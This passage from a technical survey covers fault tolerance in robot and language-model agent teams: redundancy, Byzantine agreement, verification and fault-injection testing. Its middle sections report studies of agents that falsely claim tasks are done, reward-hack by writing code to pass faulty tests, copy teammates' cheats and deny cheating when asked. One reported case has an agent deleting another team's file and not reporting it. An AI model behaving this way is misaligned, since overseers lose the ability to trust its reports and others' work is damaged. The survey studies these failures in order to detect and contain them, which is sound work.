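2. Choose the other $n-k$ members greedily, as though the bait did not exist. At each step, add the member that contributes most to this second group.

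If the worst loss removes exactly the bait, the second group remains, which the method chose to work well without the bait. If the loss includes some of the second group, the same number of bait members survive, and each is worth at least as much on its own as any second-group member lost.

In the paper's small example, with numbers chosen for illustration, camera A sees 10 targets, camera B sees 9 of those 10, and camera C sees 8 others. The team can use two cameras, and one may fail.

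| Cameras | Targets seen if neither fails | After the worst loss | Average after one random loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| B and C | 17 | 8 | 8.5 |
| A and B | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

An ordinary greedy method chooses A and C. The resilient method takes A as bait and then adds B, which sees more targets than C if A is ignored. A and B are the best pair in the worst case. Compared with A and C, they see one more target after a failure but eight fewer when nothing fails. A and C would see more targets on average unless the chance of losing a camera were above 94%.

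The method's guarantee depends on how far members can substitute for one another. Tzoumas and colleagues measure this by the curvature $\kappa$, the largest share of its own value that any member can lose when all the others are present. It is 0 if members never overlap and 1 if the others can make some member redundant, as A does to B. After the worst loss, the chosen group keeps at least this fraction of the best achievable value:

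$$\max\left(1-\kappa,\ \frac{1}{k+1}\right)\frac{1-e^{-\kappa}}{\kappa}$$

With no overlap, the method finds the best answer. In the camera example, it achieves the best value, although the formula guarantees only 32% of it. In simulations where the method chose seven members from a pool of 8 to 15 and between one and six of those seven failed, it achieved close to 98% of the best possible value. The formula guarantees only about 9% when six members fail.

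Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues (2018), in *Resilient Active Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*, applied the idea to flying robots. Every robot takes part, and each chooses one of four directions to move in. In simulations in which three or four of six robots lost their cameras, the method tracked more targets than an ordinary greedy method when an attacker chose the worst losses. When the losses were random, the two methods did about equally well.

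Both methods require a known maximum number of failures, and Zhou and colleagues also assume that the robots can always communicate. *Robust Multi-Robot Active Target Tracking Against Sensing and Communication Attacks* (2021) extends the approach to attacks that cut off communication. In *Robust and Adaptive Sequential Submodular Optimization* (2019), Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas let the planner observe each round of failures and adapt before the next.

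In a language-model team, the equivalent of a target might be a part of a program that at least one agent has read. If only one agent has read the payment code, the team loses that knowledge when the agent crashes. A coordinator could use the resilient method to decide which agents should read the same files. None of these papers tests language-model agents. Because ordinary crashes aren't aimed at the most valuable agent, planning for average losses will probably serve most teams better, except where losing one particular agent would ruin the job.

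### Sending several robots to one place

Duplicates can protect against delay as well as loss. *Resilient Assignment Using Redundant Robots on Transport Networks with Uncertain Travel Time* (Prorok, 2018) sends several robots to the same destination and counts only the first arrival.

This also has diminishing returns. If each robot's travel time is independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 60 minutes, the first of two robots arrives after 30 minutes on average, the first of three after 20, and the first of four after 15.

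Prorok's method adds the extra robots one at a time:

1. Assign one robot to each destination.
2. Draw many random samples of all the travel times together. Routes that share a road are then slow in the same samples.
3. For each unused robot, calculate how much it would reduce the average wait if it took each possible route to each destination.
4. Add the robot and route that help most, then repeat until the allowed number of robots is in use.

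The method achieves at least half of the largest possible reduction in waiting time. On simulated road networks, its results were close to those of an exhaustive search.

The second step matters because the fastest extra robot isn't always the most useful. Suppose the first robot takes 10 minutes, or 30 if a bridge is closed, which happens 20% of the time. A second robot can cross the same bridge and arrive after 12 or 32 minutes, or take another road and always arrive after 18. The bridge route is faster on average, at 16 minutes, but on it the second robot would never arrive before the first. Sending it by the other road cuts the average wait from 14 minutes to 11.6. Prorok gives a similar example, in which travel times on two overlapping routes have a correlation of 0.89 and the second robot does better to take a slower, uncorrelated route.

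Two language-model agents on one task may have the same problem. Earlier figures for coding agents fit a log-normal distribution with a log-standard deviation of 1.8. If the median run takes 10 minutes, one run in ten takes more than 100 minutes. With two independent runs, the first to finish takes more than 24 minutes only one time in ten. But if all the variation came from task difficulty, two identical agents would take equally long and the duplicate would save no time.

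Prorok treats time as the most valuable resource and doesn't penalize using extra robots, although a second version of the method uses as few robots as possible to meet a limit on waiting time. Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2011) include the price of redundancy in *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy*. Their program buys computing services to finish a task by a deadline. It may start with a cheap, unreliable provider and add a more expensive one if the task is still unfinished as the deadline approaches, or hire several cheap providers at once for an urgent task.

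In simulations, this approach did up to 130% better than approaches without redundancy. In certain scenarios it gained more than 27% on average even when the providers' durations were perfectly correlated. This is possible because providers differ in price and speed. The program can try a cheap one first and pay for a fast one only if the task turns out to be slow, which it couldn't do with two identical agents.

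### When only the agent knows its chance of failing

A coordinator has to know how reliable agents are to decide how many a task needs. If independent companies own the agents, each company may exaggerate its agents' reliability to win work. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies payments that remove this incentive.

Paying a fixed reward for success doesn't work, because an agent with no costs loses nothing by trying and would therefore report a 100% chance of success. In the paper's example, a finished task is worth 210, and three agents truthfully report their costs and chances of success.

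| Agent | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 wins the task. It receives the full value of 210 only if it succeeds, but either way it pays 110, the expected value the team would have had without it. Before its own cost, it therefore gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 110 if it fails. Its expected profit is 19, which equals what it adds to the team.

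If agent 1 claimed a 100% chance of success, it would win the task. It would then pay 129 whether or not it succeeded and receive 210 only half the time. After its cost of 30, it would lose 54 on average, so it does better by telling the truth.

Under this method, an honest agent can still lose money through bad luck. Porter and colleagues prove that when the value of one task depends on whether another succeeds, no mechanism can be truthful and efficient while also ensuring that neither the agents nor the buyer expect a loss. If two tasks are valuable only together and only one agent can do each, each agent can demand almost the whole value. The model assumes that failures are independent and assigns each task only once, so it doesn't help decide when to assign a task to more than one agent. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) extends the method to agents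 that also report how reliable they have found one another.

The payments have little use in a language-model team with a single owner. They deter deliberate exaggeration, but the forecasts described earlier were wrong for reasons unrelated to money. An agent that mistakenly expects to succeed would still win the task. The mechanism fits better where several companies hire out agents, because each company would lose money on its own overconfident forecasts and so have a reason to correct them.

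### Whether language-model agents fail together

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical and varied agents on seven sets of questions, using three small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted on an answer or debated it for four rounds. In some varied teams the agents had different personas, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician", and in others they used different models. The table shows results for voting.

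| Team | Agents | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

A team of two different agents did slightly better than a team of sixteen identical ones. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, as one would expect if extra copies mostly repeat the same mistakes.

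The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of mixing. The figures for identical teams are averages over the three models, so a mixed team may gain partly because it includes a model that is better than average. A team that already uses the best available model could gain less from mixing. The tests also used short questions and models far weaker than today's best. No agent dropped out during the tests, so they provide evidence about shared mistakes but not about shared crashes.

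Yang and colleagues also estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning each team contained from the similarity of its agents' written answers. The estimate ranges from 1, when all the answers are alike, to the number of agents, when the answers have nothing in common. On a set of science questions, it averaged 1.20 for voting teams of identical agents and 1.52 for the most varied ones. Varying only the personas raised the estimate more than varying only the models (to 1.35 versus 1.25) but improved accuracy less (by 0.2 versus 2.5 percentage points). Differently worded answers are therefore weak evidence that agents will make different mistakes.

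Even different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Mixing models may therefore help less as models improve.

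Other common causes do not involve the models' reasoning. A duplicate agent would also have stopped in the earlier cases of a shared gateway, a crashed test run and one agent's loop triggering everyone's call limit. The remedies in this table are inferences from how each cause works.

| Shared cause | What happens to a duplicate | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider has an outage | It stops too | A second provider |
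| The team reaches its limit on model calls | It waits too, and its own calls use up the limit sooner | Fewer agents, or a separate limit |
| The instructions contain a mistake | It carries out the same wrong instructions | Instructions that somebody else wrote from the original request |
| The model is weak at this kind of task | It probably makes a similar mistake | A different model |

These studies don't measure how often a shared cause stops a whole language-model team, so the 5% in the arithmetic is only an illustration. A team can estimate its own figure by recording which provider, model, machine and instructions each agent used, then checking how often agents that shared any of these failed together.

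### When extra agents make a team less reliable

The calculations so far assume that a failed agent does not harm the others. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), tested a swarm in which this was not true. The robots had to move together towards an infrared beacon, and the swarm's movement emerged from simple rules about staying close together and avoiding collisions.

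A robot that lost all power was little more than an obstacle. A robot whose motors failed while its signals kept working did more damage, because its neighbours still tried to stay near it and it acted as an anchor. Bjerknes and Winfield found that with this worst kind of partial failure, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

Extra robots add spare capacity, but each could also become an anchor. If each robot has a 1% chance of becoming an anchor, and one anchor is enough to hold back the swarm, a swarm of 100 has only a 37% chance of having none.

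A language-model agent can hold back its team in a similar way if it keeps a task that others depend on while continuing to send messages. The agent that spent 13 rounds apparently waiting for itself is one example. Duplicates don't solve this unless the team lets them take over the task and ignores the stuck agent. Time-limited contracts do both, so a team should set them up before adding more agents.

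### When a duplicate is worth its tokens

A second agent makes a difference only when the first fails and the second succeeds. Let $p$ be the chance that the first fails, $r$ the chance that the second also fails when the first has, $V$ the value of the finished task, and $C$ the cost of one attempt. If there is no time for a second attempt later, starting a duplicate is worthwhile when

$$p(1-r)V > C$$

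Suppose an attempt costs \$10, roughly the cost of a session in Carlini's compiler project, and fails 20% of the time. If failures are independent, $r$ is also 20%, and the task must be worth more than \$62.50 to justify a duplicate. With the 5% common cause from earlier, $r$ rises to 37% and the threshold to about \$79.

If the team can detect the failure and still has time to try again, it should usually wait. It then pays for the second attempt only when the first has failed, so the second attempt is worthwhile when $(1-r)V > C$. In the common-cause example, that requires a task worth only about \$16. Starting both agents together now saves nothing but time. If $D$ is the cost of the delay that a later second attempt would cause, an immediate duplicate is better only when

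$$p(1-r)D > (1-p)C$$

In the same example, the delay would have to cost more than about \$63. The threshold is lower if the coordinator can stop the duplicate as soon as the first agent succeeds. A compromise is to start the second agent partway through, as MapReduce does with its backup tasks near the end of a job.

All three rules assume the team can tell a good result from a bad one. If it can't, a duplicate may only produce a second answer that disagrees with the first.

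The value of $r$ is the hardest to guess, but a team can estimate it from its logs as the share of tasks that failed on the second attempt among those that failed on the first. If that share is 90%, a \$10 duplicate makes sense only for a task worth more than \$500, and the team would probably do better trying a different model or rewriting the instructions.

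## Checking results when agents may report falsely

A coordinator that can't distinguish good results from bad ones can't identify which tasks to reassign. Most robot methods assume that teammates are honest. If a worker falsely reports that a task is done, the coordinator takes the task off its list. Heartbeats, deadlines and contract expiry don't expose the false report, because the worker is still running, it reported on time, and its contract has already closed. The task stays undone until something that depends on it fails.

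If an agent falsely claims to be still working, the coordinator can let its contract lapse, as it could with MURDOCH's stuck robot. A false report of completion does more damage because it doesn't expire.

The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes a test built around this weakness. An agent must make a dashboard's charts load in under 150 milliseconds and still look right. A script can check both requirements, but the automatic checks on submitted code don't run that script, so the agent can mark its work as ready for review with a requirement unmet. A coordinator that counted "ready for review" as finished would then give the agent its next task.

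Agents also make false reports in live systems. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file storage and a command line. Several times, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. The study presents eleven selected cases, so it does not measure how often false reports occur.

### The Byzantine generals

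Lamport, Shostak and Pease set out the classical theory of false reports in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor that sends different messages to different agents. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

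Three agents can't solve this problem if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives the order "attack", and lieutenant B tells A that the commander's order was "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- B is the traitor, and the commander sent "attack" to both. A must attack, because the commander is loyal.
- The commander is the traitor, and sent "attack" to A and "retreat" to B.

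A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to attack in both. But in the second case, B has received "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from A, so by the same reasoning it has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then follow different orders.

A fourth agent makes the problem solvable. The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on the order it received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of its three orders. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and hold the same three orders, so they make the same decision.

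In general, a team needs at least $3f+1$ agents to tolerate $f$ traitors, so it needs seven agents for two traitors and ten for three. If $3f$ agents were enough, three agents could each simulate $f$ of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. If the commander signs its orders, B can't invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, A and B can show them to each other and use a default they agreed on in advance. With signed messages, loyal agents can agree despite any number of traitors, as long as messages arrive within a known time. Without a known limit on delays, the team needs $3f+1$ agents even with signatures.

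Byzantine agreement with signed messages doesn't check whether a report is true. If a worker signs the false message "task 7 is done", the protocol ensures only that every honest agent has the same message and knows who sent it. A language-model team with a reliable shared database already has most of that protection, since a worker can't record "done" for one reader and "not done" for another. Byzantine agreement is more useful when agents belong to different companies and have no record that they all trust.

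### Robot swarms that outvote false reports

In a robot swarm, several robots often measure the same thing, so the swarm can compare their reports. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo studied this in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020), using simulated robots that had to agree on a measurement of their surroundings while some sent false values.

Suppose robots estimate what share of a floor's tiles are white, and each repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours'. The true share is 40%, but one robot always reports 100%. The other robots' estimates move a little closer to 100% with each round, and eventually all the robots agree on the false value.

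The researchers' alternative uses a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can rewrite. A program stored in the blockchain collects the estimates and leaves out those too far from the rest. The method also stops a robot from inventing identities to gain extra votes. In a 2023 study, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo added tokens, which robots stake on their readings and lose if the readings are outliers. A robot that keeps sending false values eventually has too few tokens to report.

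These methods check each robot's reports against those of the other robots rather than against the floor itself, so if dust affects most of the sensors in the same way, the outlier may be the only accurate robot. They also need several reports about each fact, but a language-model team that divides a job usually has only one report about each task.

### One faulty agent in a language-model team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran an early experiment on this problem, reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). They put one faulty agent at a time into six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and measured the systems' performance on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The other agents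 did not know that a teammate was faulty.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | Agents discuss the work as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Agents discuss the work, and a higher-level agent sees their answers | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did best because their higher-level agent saw several versions of each answer. But the paper tested only two systems with each structure, and those systems also differed in other ways. Its conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams than it reports elsewhere, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

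A faulty agent did more harm when it assigned tasks than when it carried them out. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with five agents, accuracy on programming problems was 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

In one case from the study, an agent found a bug in its teammate's code and asked for a correction. The teammate returned the same code with a comment falsely saying it had fixed the bug, and the first agent approved it. Comments like this misled all six systems. A reviewer should therefore probably examine the code without reading the worker's description of it.

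### Errors that spread through the team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. By a second measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, amplification was about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails 40% of its tasks, a ratio of 1.3 means that the team fails 52%.

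Kim and colleagues attribute the coordinator's advantage to checking, because the coordinator can catch errors before combining the workers' results. In the independent teams, the results were joined without anyone comparing them. But checking did not guarantee a better outcome. Teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but 50% lower on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where the steps depended on one another.

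*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly reached the whole team when messages passed through a central hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralized teams. The paper treats errors like an infection. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an error passes along a link between two agents, $\delta$ the rate at which agents recover from errors, and $\rho$ a measure of how densely the team is connected. An error initially spreads if

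$$\beta\rho > \delta$$

$\rho$ is 2 for a coordinator linked to four workers and 4 for five agents all linked to one another. If errors passed along every link equally easily, they would spread faster in the fully linked team. The opposite result suggests that errors pass more easily through a hub, perhaps because workers tend to accept what a coordinator tells them.

The two studies may be compatible, because a coordinator can stop an error from reaching the other workers if it checks each result, but sends the error to all of them if it doesn't.

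### Cheating that spreads through the team

A bad result can also change how teammates behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents were given programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

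| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that saw these cheats then cheated too. A team should therefore refuse to merge cheats and also keep the rejected ones out of the shared record. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

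Warnings helped if they came before the cheat was accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A late correction, in the form of a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

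Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. A coordinator reassigning a cheating agent's rejected task should therefore probably give the successor a new context and a short description of what went wrong, without the rejected code.

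### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists cheating rates for 20 models as of December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

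The last column below shows what each rate would mean for a job with 20 tasks, if every task carried the same independent risk.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

Everyday work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios. An agent can break a rule and admit it, so cheating is not the same as reporting falsely. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

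How often a model cheats also depends on the setting. Opus 5.5 cheated in some of Gray Swan's scenarios but in none of Vaid's cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated alone but usually did so after seeing a cheat accepted. A model that rarely cheats alone may therefore still cheat in a team.

Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% to 14.1% and adds that reading the models' written reasoning also did not catch every case.

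### Four ways to check a result

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Usually small once the tests exist | Anything the tests don't cover, and code written only to pass them |
| A second agent as reviewer | Reading and judging each result | Mistakes that both agents are likely to make |
| Voting | At least two extra attempts at each task | Shared mistakes |
| A person checking a sample | The person's time | Every false report outside the sample |

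**Tests** take the least effort of these for most programming tasks, but Vaid's experiments show how a bad test can reward cheating. The harness should run the tests itself, using copies that the worker can't edit, and can also keep some tests hidden from the worker. For tasks that change something outside the code, the equivalent is to inspect the result directly, for example by checking that a server responds or that a file exists. Such checks would have exposed at least some of the false reports in *Agents of Chaos*.

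An agent can pass even a sound test for the wrong reason. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, notes that agents can pass SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, by looking up later versions of the code that already contain the fixes. This invalidates a measurement of skill, though a company that only wants a bug fixed might not object. The task's instructions therefore have to state which rules matter, because the tests can't determine this.

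**A reviewer** can catch errors that no test covers. In one of Huang and colleagues' systems, a team of three programming agents, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when the coder's instructions made it faulty. Adding a reviewer that could correct every message raised accuracy to 74.4%. When the researchers inserted errors into messages instead, accuracy fell to 40.9%, and the reviewer raised it to 67.7%. With the reviewer in place, also asking all the agents to challenge one another's work raised accuracy to 75.0% with the faulty coder and 73.8% with the inserted errors.

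These were deliberate errors in work that the underlying model could often do correctly. When the worker is wrong because the model doesn't understand the problem, a reviewer running the same model may do worse. Zhang and colleagues also observe that a judge model may analyse the same failure correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and model judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and builds tasks with planted loopholes so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

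Whether a reviewer is worth using depends on how often workers report falsely. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of false reports and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. For 1,000 reports, the results would be roughly as follows.

| False reports | Caught | Missed | Honest reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 50 |
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 46 |
| 509 | 458 | 51 | 25 |

With the most honest workers, about seven out of eight rejections are mistakes, and each mistake makes the team repeat finished work. It would then be better for the coordinator to check a rejected result a second time before reassigning the task.

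**Voting** requires several agents to do the same task. If a trusted program counts the votes, $2f+1$ agents are enough to outvote $f$ faulty ones, fewer than the $3f+1$ that Byzantine agreement requires without signatures. If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong in 10.4% of cases, and they win the vote only if they give the same wrong answer. Correlated errors between models make a wrong majority more likely than it would be if the errors were independent. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct programs may share no lines, so a team would have to compare their behavior.

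A person who checks a random sample can estimate how common false reports are, but can't remove most of them. Suppose 8 of 200 finished tasks have false reports and somebody checks 20 tasks. They have a 58% chance of finding at least one false report, but on average about seven of the eight remain. If somebody checks 60 results and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of false reports is probably below 5%. That may be good enough for a set of website descriptions, but not for 200 changes to a payment system. Sampling is most useful for auditing checks that take less effort, for instance when a person rechecks some of the results a reviewer approved.

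### Whether checking makes the robot methods usable again

If a coordinator takes a task off its list only after the result passes a check, a false "done" has the same effect as a failed attempt, because the task stays open and another agent can take it. If the check were perfect, a worker that reported falsely would cause no more trouble than one that stopped or made no progress, and the robot methods already handle both. This is the main argument that strong verification makes those methods usable again.

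In the large proof projects, a program checked each finished proof, so nobody had to trust a worker's report. Somebody still had to make sure that the statements and definitions matched what the researchers meant, because a proof checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

The argument is weaker where checking is expensive. Let $C$ be the cost of an attempt, $v$ the cost of a check and $p$ the chance that an attempt fails. If the check is perfect and attempts are independent, the average cost of an accepted result is

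$$\frac{C+v}{1-p}$$

Suppose an attempt costs \$10 and fails 20% of the time. With a \$1 automatic check, each accepted result costs \$13.75 on average, counting rejected attempts. Checking is then cheaper than accepting everything if a false result would do more than about \$19 of damage. If the check takes an hour of a specialist's time at \$50, each accepted result costs \$75, and the damage would have to exceed \$325.

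Some tasks have no dependable check that is practical to run on every result. A reviewer can confirm that the sources in a research summary exist, but would have to repeat much of the search to find out whether an important one is missing. A coordinator's plan is also hard to check before the work is done, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that faults at the coordinator level do the most harm.

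Verification works fairly well for formal proofs and well-tested code, but most jobs also include tasks that are harder to check, so it doesn't solve the problem in general. For these, the coordinator can mark a task as "reported" until something confirms it, and keep a list of the tasks that relied on it. If the report turns out to be false, the coordinator can reopen the task and recheck the work that depended on it.

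## Testing a team by making agents fail

Natural failures are too rare and too varied to show whether a team can recover from losing an agent, so engineers cause failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies a version of this practice, known as chaos engineering, to language-model agents. Chaos engineering grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's own running services.

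### Choosing the failure and the moment

A basic test of a language-model team covers six failures.

| Failure | How to cause it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | End the agent's process and delete its container | Detection and handover |
| Stall | Block the agent's model calls while its harness keeps sending heartbeats | Checks on progress |
| Slow down | Delay every model reply to one agent | Handling of stragglers |
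| Lose messages | Discard one chosen message, or a random share of them | Duplicated tasks and tasks without an owner |
| Report false completion | Discard the agent's upload but tell it that the upload succeeded | Checks on results |
| Return after absence | Pause the agent until its task has a new owner, then resume it | Protection of the successor's work |

The method for false completion comes from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which blocked changes to airline bookings while the booking tool still returned "success". This makes an honest agent report falsely, so no agent has to be told to lie. To inject wrong work instead of missing work, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests altering a correct output from a clean run to match one of the 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues identified.

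The tester should inject a failure when a chosen event occurs rather than at a set time, because ten minutes into a run one agent may still be reading while another has almost finished. The timing of a failure can decide the outcome. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded messages at different stages of web administration tasks. When the lost message was an observation from the middle of the work, the table of data arrived again later in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. When the lost message was the final evidence, all 110 runs failed because the worker had already stopped using its tools.

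Tests are especially informative when they make a coding agent fail after it has read the code but before it has saved anything, after it has saved part of its work, or after it has finished but before it has reported.

Before the run, the tester should choose at random which agent will fail and when, then confirm from the logs that the failure happened. Zhou and colleagues found that 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their target. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) couldn't confirm 500 lost or delayed responses on each of two platforms and ran a separate experiment with better records. Leaving out runs in which the team breaks down before the planned failure makes the team look better than it is, so the tester should also report a completion rate that counts those runs as failures.

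### Fair comparisons

Each job should also run without an injected failure. This control shows how often the team fails anyway and how often it replaces healthy agents. Zhou and colleagues use it to calculate what they call clean-conditional loss:

$$L = \frac{\text{jobs that succeed without the fault but fail with it}}{\text{jobs that succeed without the fault}}$$

Suppose a team finishes 36 of 40 jobs in a control run without a fault, and 27 of those 36 in a run with a fault. The loss is 25%, but language-model agents vary from run to run even without a fault. If every job has a 90% chance of success each time, a second control run would also fail about 10% of the 36 jobs. Running the control twice shows how much of the loss is ordinary variation.

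Comparing the team's recovery methods with restarting the whole job after a failure helps show whether they are worth having. If a two-hour job fails halfway through and the coordinator notices ten minutes later, a restart finishes after 3 hours and 10 minutes. Reassignment is worth having if it finishes sooner than that or uses fewer tokens, but for a ten-minute job it may do neither.

The other comparison is with a single agent that has the same model, tools and deadline. It should save its work as regularly as the team does, and the tester should make it fail too.

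### What to measure

Let $t_f$ be the time of the failure, $t_d$ the time the team detects it, and $t_r$ the time a successor reaches the point where the failed agent stopped. Let $w_f$ be the work the agent had done when it failed, measured in working time, and $w_s$ the part of that work a successor can use. Let $a_j$ be the number of times agents carry out step $j$ of the job, and let $K_f$ and $K_0$ be the number of tokens the team uses with and without the failure.

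| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | Jobs that pass hidden tests by the deadline ÷ jobs started |
| Time to detect | $t_d - t_f$ |
| Time to recover | $t_r - t_f$ |
| Work lost | $w_f - w_s$ |
| Work repeated | $\sum_j (a_j - 1)$, over steps done at least once |
| Conflict rate | Changes that clash with a teammate's ÷ all changes |
| Extra tokens | $(K_f - K_0)/K_0$ |

Suppose a coder fails at minute 40, having last saved its work at minute 25. The lead notices at minute 48, and a successor reaches the point where the coder failed at minute 70. The time to detect is 8 minutes, the time to recover is 30 minutes, and the team has lost 15 minutes of work. If the successor starts at once and works at the same speed, detecting the failure and redoing the lost work take 23 of the 30 minutes, and the successor probably spent the other 7 learning the task.

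A run that never recovers has no recovery time, so an average that leaves it out can be misleading. If a team recovers after five minutes in six of ten runs and never recovers in the other four, its average recovery time is five minutes. It is better to report the share of runs that recover within a fixed time.

Actions outside the repository, such as payments, need separate measures. Xu distinguishes four bad outcomes:

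- A duplicate effect happens more than once.
- A lost effect never happens, although the system reports that it did.
- An orphaned effect happens, but the system has no record of completing it.
- An ambiguous outcome is one where the system can't tell whether the effect happened.

Xu's results show that a test should measure more than duplicates. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, a system with the full set of protections produced no duplicates, while each of three simpler systems produced 117. Xu then switched off the full system's check of the outside service after a crash. The system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Protection also slowed normal work, with the full system handling only about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. A test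 should therefore record overhead even when nothing fails.

### Measuring recovery and learning

Parker, who designed ALLIANCE, later worked with Kannan on measures of fault tolerance for robot teams. Their overall score adds up the value $u_j$ of each completed task and subtracts a penalty for each failed one:

$$P = \sum_{\text{completed}} u_j - \sum_{\text{failed}} c_j\,q_j \sum_{i=1}^{q_j}(1-\rho_{ij})$$

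Here $c_j$ is the cost of failing task $j$, $q_j$ is the number of failed attempts, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of faults in attempt $i$ that the robots diagnosed and recovered from without human help.

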